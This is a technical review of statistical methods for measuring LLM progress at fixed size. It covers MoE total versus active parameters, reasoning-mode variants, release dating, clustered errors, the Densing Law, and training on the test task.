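Public models differ in many ways besides their parameter counts. Researchers who study scaling laws avoid this problem by training their own models and varying one property at a time. Most of these experiments measure loss, which combines recall with grammar, reasoning and everything else that helps to predict text.

Clark and colleagues made an early attempt in 2022. They varied model size and the number of experts but trained every model on the same amount of data. They concluded that routed models were more efficient only up to a certain size. Their formula, as Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, write it, is

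loss = a · Ê^δ · (active)^(α + γ · ln Ê)

where Ê is an adjusted number of experts and the other letters are fitted constants. The number of experts also appears in the exponent of active size, so the benefit of adding experts depends on how large the model already is. In the nested regression, b₂ would then change with active size, and a researcher would need to add the product of the two size terms to detect this.

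The fixed amount of data affected the result. Ludziejewski and colleagues varied the number of training tokens across more than 280 models, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. For a budget of 10²² operations, the optimum under their fitted law is 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion training tokens for a dense model, and 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts. More experts always lowered the loss for a given budget, as long as the developer adjusted model size and data to match.

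Their most useful comparison for trend regressions holds both total size and training compute fixed. MoE models with 1.1 billion total parameters and either two or four experts reached a lower loss than a dense model of the same size. The MoE models used 36 and 61 percent less computation per token, respectively, so they could train on more data within the same compute budget. When public MoE models match or beat dense models with the same total parameter count, part of the reason may therefore be extra training data. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) similarly notes that, at equal total size, the share of active weights largely determines how many more tokens an MoE model must process to use the same compute as a dense one.

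Abnar and colleagues varied total size and sparsity, from fully dense models to models that skipped 98 percent of their experts, with budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations. As sparsity rose, the best total size for a given budget went up, the best active size went down, and the loss fell. The result changed when they fixed total size. Some intermediate level of sparsity was then best, and for models with up to about 500 million parameters the dense version usually won. They summarized the results in the formula

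loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/[(1 − S)^δ · N^γ] + e

where N is total parameters, D is training tokens and S is sparsity. The product (1 − S) · N is roughly the active count, so the formula uses information about both.

Later studies also needed both total and active size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao et al., 2025) included them in a scaling law along with the amount of data, the number of active experts and the share of experts that every token uses. The law predicted the loss of models with up to 9 billion total parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) refitted the formula from *Parameters vs FLOPs* to new training runs, using a somewhat different definition of sparsity, and found the same pattern at all five budgets it tested.

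One theoretical result favors active parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on a model's error in which active size, not total size, determines how quickly the error falls. The number of experts appears only in a penalty for learning the routing, which grows with the logarithm of that number. Taken literally, the bound implies that b₂ is zero or slightly negative. But extra experts could still reduce the actual error, because the result is only an upper bound. The result also concerns learning a function with regular structure, which poorly describes memorizing the opening dates of thousands of unrelated museums.

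Extra experts may also help less when data is scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares models with about 82 million active parameters and between 82 and 765 million total parameters, along with larger models of up to 8.5 billion. It reports that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same data. Two MoE models with the same active and total counts could therefore gain different amounts from their inactive weights if one repeated its data more.

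#### Knowledge and reasoning

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether knowledge and reasoning depend on different parameter counts. They trained models of three widths with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which each token used 2 to 16. All the models were trained on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific writing and code.

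On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, accuracy rose steadily as the number of experts grew. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though training loss kept improving. Models with more active parameters reached a higher peak accuracy. With few active parameters, sparser models did better on both kinds of test, but with many, denser models did better in mathematics. Programming tests showed the same reversal.

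The amount of data per parameter explains part of the decline. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Larger models had too little data to train each expert well. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised scores, but neither removed the decline. Nakamura and colleagues note that with more training data, the optimum might shift towards sparser models, even for reasoning. The exact turning point probably does not apply to commercial models, which are trained on far more text.

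Abnar and colleagues found a weaker version of the same split. Among models with equal training loss, sparsity made no difference to scores on tests of world knowledge, commonsense and language understanding, but denser models did better on reading comprehension. Prompting models to reason step by step, which adds computation without adding parameters, also helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar active parameter count.

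These experiments support using total parameters in trend regressions for recall tests. For mathematics and programming tests, neither count is reliable alone, and b₂ should be smaller than b₁. b₂ may be negative among models that are very sparse for the amount of data they saw. A linear term for log(total/active) would average over the rise and the fall, so researchers with enough models should also try a squared term. They should estimate the weight on total parameters separately for each benchmark, because using the value near 1 from Li's recall test could hide progress in mathematics.

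### Why an MoE indicator misses growing sparsity

If sparser models reach a lower loss for the same budget, developers have a reason to keep increasing the ratio of total to active parameters, and published counts show that some have done so. Most of the Qwen models below include both counts in their names.

| Model | Year | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Total/active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
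| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 2025 | 80 | 3 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2026 | 35 | 3 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2026 | 122 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 397 | 17 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 | 8 (input), 16 (output) | 69 or 35 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 2026 | 35 | 3 | 12 |

The ratio of total to active parameters more than doubled between the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. It hardly changed among the Qwen models of around 30 billion parameters, unless Qwen4's lookup table counts towards the total. The trend towards sparser models is therefore uneven, and its strength in a regression depends on which model sizes the sample includes.

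The choice of parameter count changes the estimated improvement between the two large Qwen models by about 5 points. The newer model scored 64.7 percent on Li's test and the older one 54.7, a gain of 10 points. If scores rise 15 points per tenfold increase in parameters, growth in total parameters explains 3.4 points of the gain, leaving 6.6 points as improvement at fixed size. The active count fell from 22 to 17 billion, which would predict a loss of 1.7 points, so the estimated improvement at fixed active size is 11.7 points.

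An indicator variable for MoE models cannot correct for growth in the ratio of total to active parameters, because it adds the same number of points to every MoE model, whether the ratio is 6 or 60. It can absorb the average difference between dense and MoE models, but any further growth in the ratio still looks like progress.

In a hypothetical example, four models have 10 billion active parameters each, and the score is again 20 + 15 · log₁₀(total). Two are dense models, one from January 2025 and one from January 2026, and both score 35. The other two are MoE models. The one from January 2025 has 40 billion total parameters and scores 44, and the one from January 2026 has 160 billion and scores 53. A regression on active size, date and an MoE indicator fits one time trend to both groups, so it averages the dense models' gain of 0 and the MoE models' gain of 9. This gives an estimate of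 4.5 points a year, although models with the same total size have not improved. If the 2026 sample contained more MoE models and fewer dense ones, the false trend would be closer to 9.

Replacing the indicator with log(total/active) removes the false trend in this example. The variable is zero for a dense model, 0.6 for the first MoE model and 1.2 for the second, so it captures both the switch to MoE and the later increase in sparsity.

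## Reasoning modes that share the same weights

Switching on a reasoning mode doesn't change a model's weights, so its total and active parameter counts stay the same, but its score can change a great deal. In Li's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 60.1 percent without reasoning and 77.3 percent with it. On Li's line of score against size, the lower score corresponds to 181 billion parameters and the higher one to 2.2 trillion.

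Including both rows in a trend regression creates three problems. The model uses more computation per answer in reasoning mode, which parameter count does not record. Both rows come from the same weights, so they provide less information than rows from two unrelated models would. And if the reasoning variant was released after the original model, the researcher has to choose between two release dates.

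### Computation that parameter count leaves out

A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates. A model with 10 billion active parameters therefore uses about 4 × 10¹² operations to answer in 200 tokens. If it first writes 3,800 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 8 × 10¹³ operations, or 20 times as many, but its recorded size is still 10 billion.

Prices give a rough idea of how much extra computation reasoning uses. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tested 50 models on 100 hard multiple-choice questions in actuarial science, including six models in both a standard and a reasoning setting. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 85 to 98 percent, at 4.7 times the cost. Anthropic charged the same price per token in both settings, so the extra cost came from extra tokens.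 Most of the other five gained 1 to 4 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2.

On a test of 100 questions, a gain of 1 to 4 points is only one to four more correct answers. The instructions also told models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so models in the standard setting could not work through a calculation in their replies. The gap might be smaller for users who let a model explain its answers.

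An indicator variable for reasoning mode has the same value whether the setting doubles the computation or multiplies it by 20. Where evaluators have recorded the number of tokens per answer, the logarithm of that number is a more precise control.

### What the extra computation does to factual recall

Li compared 30 pairs of standard and reasoning variants, most of them closed models. Reasoning raised the score in 18 pairs. The average change was a gain of 2.3 points, but individual changes ranged from −11.0 to +17.3. In Li's per-model results, the median gain is below 1 point, and 17 of the 30 pairs changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

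Li attributes the losses largely to models that refuse more often when they reason. The same results suggest that refusals also explain the largest gains. The table shows the approximate percentage of questions each model left unanswered in the fifth of the test's seven difficulty tiers, calculated by subtracting the percentages of correct and wrong answers from 100.

| Model | Score, standard | Score, reasoning | Unanswered, standard | Unanswered, reasoning |
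|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.1 | 77.3 | 64% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.1 | 70.7 | 74% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.6 | 61.6 | 15% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 1% | 1% |

V4-Pro's weights seem to have already contained most of the answers it left out when reasoning was off. Of the fifth-tier questions it attempted, it got about 94 percent right without reasoning and 88 percent right with it. If the additional answers had been guesses, its accuracy on attempted questions would have fallen much further. GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, answered nearly everything in both settings, and its score hardly changed.

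On this test, then, the coefficient on the reasoning indicator partly measures how often models attempt an answer. It is a poor guide to the gain in mathematics or programming, where the intermediate steps can produce an answer that the model has not stored. Li found that across all pairs the benefit was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh, which is consistent with the view that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it already stores, without adding new ones.

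### Which release date a variant gets

Li gives a reasoning variant the same release date as its base model if the two share weights. Both then have the same size and date, so the difference between their scores cannot directly affect the time coefficient.

Dating a reasoning variant later than its base model would make the benefit of reasoning look like progress over time. Suppose a developer releases three models of equal size at months 0, 12 and 24. Each scores 50 in standard mode and 56 in reasoning mode, so nothing improves from one release to the next. If the researcher gives both modes the base model's date, the fitted slope is zero. If the researcher dates each reasoning variant six months after its base, the scores in order of date are 50, 56, 50, 56, 50 and 56, and the slope is 0.086 points a month, or about 1 point a year. Adding a reasoning indicator returns the slope to zero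 here, because the gain is the same 6 points every time.

The rule makes little difference to Li's own result, because the 100 open-weight models in the trend regression include both variants from only seven of the 30 pairs: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, V4-Flash and V3.2; Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash; Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B; and GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that dating these seven reasoning rows six months later would raise the time coefficient by only about 0.01 points a month.

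The base model's date is clearly right for a reasoning mode when a single release includes a switch between modes. But when a developer adds reasoning through further training, the resulting model has new weights and needs its own date. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base as V3 and released it later, so any gain over V3 is part of the developer's progress between the two releases. On Li's test the gain was small, from 68.8 to 70.3 percent. Leaderboards do not always make clear whether a "thinking" label means a switchable mode or a model with further training.

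### Why repeated weights overstate precision

Two rows from the same weights share most of their error: if a model knows unusually little for its size, it will probably score low in both modes. Let σ² be the variance of one row's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of two rows with the same weights. The average of m such rows then has variance

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

whereas the usual formula assumes σ²/m. Size and date are constant within a pair, so only the pair's average score affects the size and time coefficients, and the factor in square brackets carries over to their variances. With m = 2 and ρ = 0.8, it is 1.8. The true standard error is therefore √1.8 ≈ 1.34 times the reported one, about a third larger.

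That result assumes every model appears twice. If paired rows supply only a share s of the information about the time coefficient, the factor is 1 + ρs. The seven pairs in Li's regression make up 14 of the 100 rows, and if they carry 14 percent of the information, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.14 ≈ 1.11. The standard error then rises by about 5 percent, from 0.099 to 0.104 points a month. The share depends on how far each model's date lies from the typical date for its size. The paired models are recent, which increases their influence, but they are also mostly large, which makes a recent date less unusual.

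A correlation of 0.8 is close to what the data show. The errors of the two variants, measured from Li's fit on size alone, have a correlation of about 0.75 across the seven pairs. V4-Pro is the main exception, scoring 12 points below the fitted line when it doesn't use reasoning and 5 points above it when it does. Excluding V4-Pro raises the correlation to about 0.98.

Li's conclusion still holds after the correction. Even if the paired rows supplied all the information, the standard error would be 0.133, and the estimate of 0.131 would still be nearly 9 standard errors below the 1.29 points a month that Li derived from the Densing Law. The estimate would also be one standard error from zero instead of 1.3, but that is not evidence for a flat trend, because a wider interval is compatible with more trends, including modest growth.

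Other rows in the sample share earlier training but not identical weights. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B are related, and NVIDIA and DeepSeek each trained a model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. These models have different release dates, so the simple factor does not apply to them. Their correlated errors widen the uncertainty in the trend if the related models were all released early or all released late for their size, and can narrow it if some were early and others late.

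### When the reasoning models are also the newest

Comparing results from the same weights with reasoning on and off separates the effect of reasoning from that of release date. Most datasets contain few such pairs, so the comparison is between older standard models and newer reasoning models.

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, tested 38 models from 2023 to 2025 on Japanese children's riddles, many of which depend on puns or taking written characters apart. On 120 riddles that people also attempted, accuracy averaged 7.6 percent for non-reasoning models, 17.6 percent for reasoning models and 52.9 percent for people. Parameter count did not predict accuracy, but accuracy rose with release date, and GPT-5, the newest model, scored highest.

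The 10-point gap between reasoning and standard models could produce what looks like fast progress unrelated to size. Suppose neither group improves over time, the reasoning models are on average 12 months newer, and release dates within each group have a standard deviation of 4 months. With 16 standard and 19 reasoning models, as in the study's group comparison, a regression on date alone would show a gain of 0.58 points a month, or about 7 points a year.

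Adding a reasoning indicator removes this bias but leaves the estimate imprecise. In the example, release date and reasoning status have a correlation of 0.83, which multiplies the standard error of the time coefficient by 1.8. A single new model with a very high score, such as GPT-5, can then change the coefficient considerably, so the researcher should refit without it. Mizumoto and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the reasons for GPT-5's result.

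The study also shows how repeated observations of the same model can make an estimate look too precise. On all 201 riddles, the odds of a correct answer were 2.29 times as high for reasoning models as for the others, with a 95 percent interval from 1.99 to 2.64. Treating all 7,035 answers from the 35 models as independent gives the same interval. With 201 answers per model, even a correlation of 0.02 between answers from one model would multiply the variance by 1 + 200 × 0.02 = 5 and the standard error by 2.2. The models did differ widely, even within the reasoning group, where Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 10.9 percent of the riddles and Grok 4 solved 37.6 percent. The gap between the two groups is probably real, but the interval should be much wider.

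Researchers also disagree about which models count as reasoning models. Mizumoto and colleagues put GPT-5 in the reasoning group, whereas Schmidt lists it as a standard model. Li has separate rows for GPT-5 with and without a thinking label, but their scores are close, at 76.5 and 75.8 percent. Li's table also does not mark Alibaba's QwQ-32B as a reasoning model, although the row is named "qwq-32b-think". Like random errors in recorded size, inconsistent labels can shift part of the reasoning effect into the time coefficient.

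### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep one row for each set of weights, but the researcher needs a rule for choosing the row. Keeping only standard-mode rows would remove 34 of the 100 rows in Li's sample, including 27 that have no standard counterpart. Dropping only the seven duplicates keeps 93 rows, but the sample still mixes the two modes and needs an indicator for reasoning mode.

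An indicator corrects for a growing share of reasoning rows. It does nothing about their dependence, and it assigns every model the same gain. In Li's regression that gain is 2.77 points, which is far too small for V4-Pro and has the wrong sign for V4-Flash, whose score fell by 1.8 points with reasoning. If the gain has changed over time, the researcher can add an interaction between mode and date:

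score = b₀ + b₁ · log(size) + b₂ · date + c · R + d · (R × date)

where R is 1 for a reasoning row and 0 for a standard one. The trend is b₂ for standard rows and b₂ + d for reasoning rows. Estimating d takes reasoning models from a wide range of dates. Li's sample begins in September 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released R1, so it cannot show how large the gain from reasoning would have been in the early models.

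Clustered standard errors account for this dependence. The researcher groups the rows by base weights and allows errors within a group to be correlated in any way. This changes the standard errors but not the coefficients. The method needs a fairly large number of groups, and Li's sample would have 93. Broader groups can also cover looser relationships, such as all the models trained from one Llama base.

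A random effect changes the estimates as well as the errors. It adds a term u to the equation, which takes one value for all rows with the same weights, alongside an ordinary error e for each row. The correlation within a pair is then

ρ = variance of u / (variance of u + variance of e)

and the fit gives a pair the weight of 2/(1 + ρ) independent rows, or 1.11 rows when ρ is 0.8. Models with many variants therefore cannot dominate the trend. A random effect for each model family works in the same way but groups more rows together. Both versions assume that u is unrelated to size and date, which would fail if, for example, the families that appeared late were also unusually good.

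Subtracting the standard score from the reasoning score within each pair gives the cleanest estimate of what reasoning adds, because it cancels size, date, training data and everything else the two rows share. For the same reason, these differences cannot be used to estimate b₂. Among the seven open-weight pairs in Li's regression, the average gain is 3.2 points with a standard error of 2.4, and excluding V4-Pro lowers the average to 0.9. The indicator's coefficient of 2.77 is consistent with these figures, but seven pairs are too few to confirm it.

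For a sample like Li's, a reasoning-mode indicator with errors clustered by base weights is a sensible default, since it handles both the changing mix of modes and the repeated weights. Refitting with one row per set of weights is a useful check. Random effects are worth the extra assumption mainly when some models have many more variants than others.

### The bias from keeping only the best score

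Many rankings keep one row per model by choosing the variant with the higher score, as Li does in the main table of closed models. This favors models with more than one scored variant.

Across Li's 30 pairs, the better variant scores on average 2.9 points above the standard one. Always choosing the reasoning variant would add 2.3 points, so about 0.6 points come from picking whichever mode did better for each model. On Li's calibration line, which rises 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, a 2.9-point gain corresponds to a model 1.5 times as large.

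This affects a trend when reasoning modes become more common. If no model has one at the start of a two-year sample and every model has one at the end, keeping the best score adds about 2.9/24 = 0.12 points a month to the time coefficient, nearly as much as Li's estimate of 0.13.

The bias from taking the best score grows with the number of settings, even if none is truly better than the others. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of two settings will on average be 0.8 points above the model's true level, the best of three 1.3 points, and the best of five 1.7. DeepSeek's V4 has three modes, and Qwen4-35B-A3B has five, counting the option to switch reasoning off. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the setting, such as the developer's default, before looking at the scores. The best score is still a reasonable measure of what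 a model can achieve, provided old and new models had the same number of tries.

### Finding shared weights through shared mistakes

To group rows by base weights, a researcher has to know which models share them. For open-weight models, the researcher can usually tell from the model files or the developer's documentation. For closed models, Li's comparison of wrong answers can suggest which ones share a base.

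Li uses 400 questions from the fifth and sixth tiers. For each pair of models, the method takes the questions that both answered wrongly, leaving out refusals, and calculates

similarity = number of identical wrong answers / number of questions both got wrong

Li treats a similarity of 0.30 or more as a sign of a shared base if the models' correct answers also overlap strongly. Values from 0.10 to 0.30 suggest a common ancestor with further training, and values below 0.10 suggest separate training. Among pairs from different developers with at least ten joint mistakes, the median similarity is zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer on 23 of 41 questions, a similarity of 0.56.

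Many of the counts are much smaller. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 agreed on 8 of 9 joint mistakes, which is strong evidence despite the small number. Anthropic also describes 4.1 as an update to the same model. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on 3 of 33, and Li classes them as separately trained, but the 95 percent interval for that proportion is about 3 to 24 percent, which includes values that Li would interpret as a sign of a common ancestor. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 agreed on 5 of 22, with an interval of about 10 to 43 percent. Li describes this pair as related in the text but classes it as independent in the detailed table because the correct answers overlap too little.

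Further training can also hide the fact that two models are related. Nemotron-70B is NVIDIA's retrained version of Llama 3.1 70B. Both models correctly answered 81 percent of the questions that at least one of them got right, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 1 of the 12 questions they both missed. Judged only by their shared wrong answers, they would count as separately trained.

False matches also occur. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared half of its 12 joint mistakes with Llama 3 70B and also matched models from OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba, but it cannot have the same weights as all of them. Li suspects Baidu trained it on text written by several other models, though overlapping web data could have a similar effect. With about 14,000 pairs of models from different developers, some high values will also arise by chance.

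The method is therefore more useful for suggesting groups than for proving them. A researcher can cluster the errors using only the documented relationships, then add the suspected ones and check whether the interval for the time coefficient changes enough to matter.

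## Why the time trend differs between benchmarks

Li found almost no gain in factual recall at fixed size, while the Densing Law estimates that the effective size of the best open models doubles every few months. Both could be right, since better training may affect factual recall and reasoning differently. But the two estimates also define progress differently, and some of the apparent difference between abilities may come from how developers prepare models for tests and how often models decline to answer.

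### How the Densing Law measures progress

Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure each model's effective size against a family of reference models and divide it by the actual size:

capability density = effective size / actual size

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

No one has trained a reference model of every size, so the method relies on two fitted curves. The first relates size to loss, which here measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer to a test question:

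loss = a · N^(−α) + b · D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The second curve is S-shaped and converts loss into a benchmark score. To find a model's effective size, the researchers run both curves backwards, from score to loss and from loss to size. The last step needs a value for D, because a reference model of any size would do better with more training. They set it to D₀ = 1 trillion tokens, which gives

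effective size = [(loss − b · D₀^(−β)) / a]^(−1/α)

The exponent makes effective size very sensitive to small changes in loss. If α were 0.3, for example, a 20 percent cut in the part of the loss that depends on size would double effective size.

The reference models are also much smaller than most of the models they help measure. They have 5 million to 828 million parameters, and the largest was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens. An effective size of several billion parameters at a trillion tokens is therefore an extrapolation in both size and data. Xiao and colleagues checked that the second curve predicted the scores of two larger models from their loss, but this check does not test the step from size to loss.

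Because D₀ is fixed, density counts extra training as progress. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and the paper attributes most of the rise in density to more and better data. Counting extra training this way is reasonable for someone who wants to know how small a useful model can be, but it means that a rise in density does not show that developers get more from the same training budget.

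The preprint covers 29 open base models, which are models without later training to follow instructions. The oldest is Llama 1, from February 2023. Scores come from MMLU, the reasoning test BBH, the mathematics test MATH, and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers take the highest density at each date, called the upper envelope, and fit

ln(highest density) = A · t + B

where t is in days. They estimate A at 0.0073, so density doubles every ln(2)/0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months, the figure Li tested.

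The rate also depends on the reference family. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows this for a related measure, the factor by which a newer algorithm reduces the compute needed for a given result. This factor grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but does not grow at all when measured against another reference. The results differ because some improvements reduce compute by a larger factor at larger scale.

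Density could have the same problem. Suppose the reference models' loss falls in proportion to N^(−0.30) and a newer method's loss in proportion to N^(−0.33). A new model with N parameters then matches a reference model with N^1.1, so its density is N^0.1. Making the new model ten times larger raises its density by 26 percent without any change in method. The density trend would then still include some of the growth in model size that density should remove. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

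### The best model and the average model

An upper envelope follows the best models, while Li's regression follows the average. The envelope can rise even if the average does not, because more models give more chances of a record. Suppose densities have no trend and vary randomly, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The best of 29 models will typically be about two standard deviations above the average, so the record will rise about fourfold from a typical first model. The preprint's densities rose from below 0.1 for Llama 1 to about 3 for the best later models, which is at least five doublings. Chance records could account for perhaps two of those doublings.

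Li's results allow the same comparison for factual recall. For each open model, Li lists the size predicted from its score divided by its actual size. This ratio is a capability density with Li's calibration line as the reference. Mistral 7B, the oldest model in the trend sample, has a ratio of 1.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released about two and a half years later, has the highest ratio, 5.4. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 12 to 13 months, whereas the average trend in Li's regression implies one every 33 months.

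The envelope is a better guide than the regression to what a leading developer can achieve at a given size, but the regression is a better guide to what a typical release achieves. Comparing Li's average with the Densing Law's envelope therefore exaggerates their disagreement. Even so, the best models improved far more slowly on Li's test than the Densing Law would predict.

### Time slopes on five tests

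Li also collected developers' published scores on four other benchmarks: SimpleQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions). Li fitted the scores on each benchmark to log size and date. The last column of the table, calculated by rearranging the earlier conversion formula, shows how many points a tenfold increase in size would have to add for the time slope to equal a doubling every 3.5 months.

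| Test | Models | R² (size alone) | Points per month at fixed size | Size coefficient needed for a 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKP | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 | 1.0 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 | 6.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 | 9.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 | 23.1 |

The IKP slope is estimated from the 93 calibration models, so it is slightly lower than the 0.13 from the main regression. At the other extreme, GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 24 points a year among models of the same size.

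Li attributes the pattern to the limit on storing facts. He divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. An opening year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store, however good the training is. By contrast, one method solves all quadratic equations, and better training may produce a more compact representation of it.

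The order of the slopes fits this explanation, but their sizes are harder to interpret. Li describes the GPQA result as exactly what the Densing Law predicts, which is true only if a tenfold increase in size adds about 23 points. A one-point gain also represents different amounts of progress on different tests, because strong models are close to the maximum score on MMLU but have more room to improve on GPQA.

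SimpleQA is the only independent check on the flat factual trend, and it includes just ten models. Suppose scores vary by 4 points around the fitted line, release dates have a standard deviation of 8 months, and date and log size have a correlation of 0.5. The time slope would then have a standard error of about 0.19 points per month and a 95 percent interval of roughly ±0.45. Ten models would therefore hardly be enough to distinguish a flat trend from one nearly as steep as MMLU's.

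The slopes also come from different sets of models. Li refitted IKP on each benchmark's models to compare how well size explains the scores, and size explained the IKP scores better every time. But the IKP time slope in the table comes from all 93 models. A fairer test would compare time slopes on the same 30 models, so that differences between the samples could not affect the comparison.

Developers choose which scores to publish, how many worked examples to put in the prompt, and whether to use a reasoning mode. Most of these tables leave out the smallest models, so the slopes mainly reflect medium and large models. The Densing Law uses scores from developers' technical reports where possible, so the same reporting differences can affect its results.

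Li's comparison doesn't control for reasoning mode, which matters most on the tests with the steepest slopes. If reasoning adds 20 points on GPQA Diamond and the share of reasoning models at a given size grows by 4 percentage points a month, omitting the control adds 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 points a month to the estimated slope, or two-fifths of the GPQA slope. If reasoning adds only 2 points on a factual test, the same omission adds 0.08 points a month. Part of the gap in slopes between factual and reasoning tests could therefore come from the growing use of reasoning modes, even if developers had not fit more ability into the same weights.

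### Training on the test task

MMLU doesn't fit neatly into Li's division, because it tests a lot of factual knowledge but still shows a rising trend. Its multiple-choice format may partly explain this. A model has to read four labeled options and reply with a letter, a skill developers can train without teaching it new facts.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies this kind of preparation, which it calls training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, except including the test questions themselves. For instance, Qwen's developers mixed instruction-following examples into the main training data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training data to resemble question answering. The preparation can also be indirect, as when Meta chose the data mixture for Llama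 3 partly by checking which mixtures led to better benchmark results.

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. They then fitted

score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · New

C is training compute and r is the score from random guessing. The constant c marks the amount of compute at which models begin to beat chance, and α is the gain from more compute beyond that point. New is an indicator equal to 1 for models trained after November 2023, by which time developers' technical reports had begun to mention such practices. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same training compute. The researchers clustered the standard errors by model family.

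Newer models scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training (fine-tuning) and retested it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and both gaps became small and statistically insignificant.

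A second experiment makes it less likely that so much extra training erased real differences between models. Using only older models, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each on the task data. The fine-tuned copies gained an advantage similar to that of the newer models, and fine-tuning both groups then removed it. Scores still rose with compute after the adjustment, so the models had not all reached a common ceiling.

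#### Changing the question format

The researchers also varied the format while keeping the questions the same. The standard method for HellaSwag and ARC, a test of school science, compares the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, a large advantage appeared, and giving every model the same fine-tuning removed it. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers scored MMLU by the likelihood of each answer.

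The newer models therefore seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more. This agrees with Li's finding that factual knowledge did not improve at fixed size, but it makes MMLU weaker evidence that other abilities did. If the newer models were released a year later on average, a 7-point lead would amount to 0.58 points a month, the same as Li's MMLU slope. The match is partly luck, since Li's analysis uses more recent models and controls for parameters instead of compute.

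#### Compute and parameters give different answers

The difference in controls also limits what the experiment implies for the Densing Law. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train. Meta released the two models nine months apart, so the size needed for that performance fell almost ninefold, halving about every three months. This is as fast as the Densing Law predicts, even though performance per unit of training compute did not improve. Meta achieved this reduction mainly by training the smaller model on far more text.

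A rapid rise in ability at fixed size can therefore be real even if algorithms have barely improved. Li's explanation would then need a small change to allow that longer training may keep improving a fixed-size model's procedures after its capacity for facts is full or nearly full. Researchers could test this by giving all the models equal preparation for each test and then fitting the scores to parameter count and date.

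The answer could also differ for recent models, because the 56 base models in the experiment predate today's reasoning models, which developers train heavily on mathematics and programming problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did find evidence of the same problem on five other benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and BBH, and among 36 instruction and chat models. Choosing base models, as Xiao and colleagues did for the Densing Law, does not avoid the problem, because developers now include task data in the main training run.

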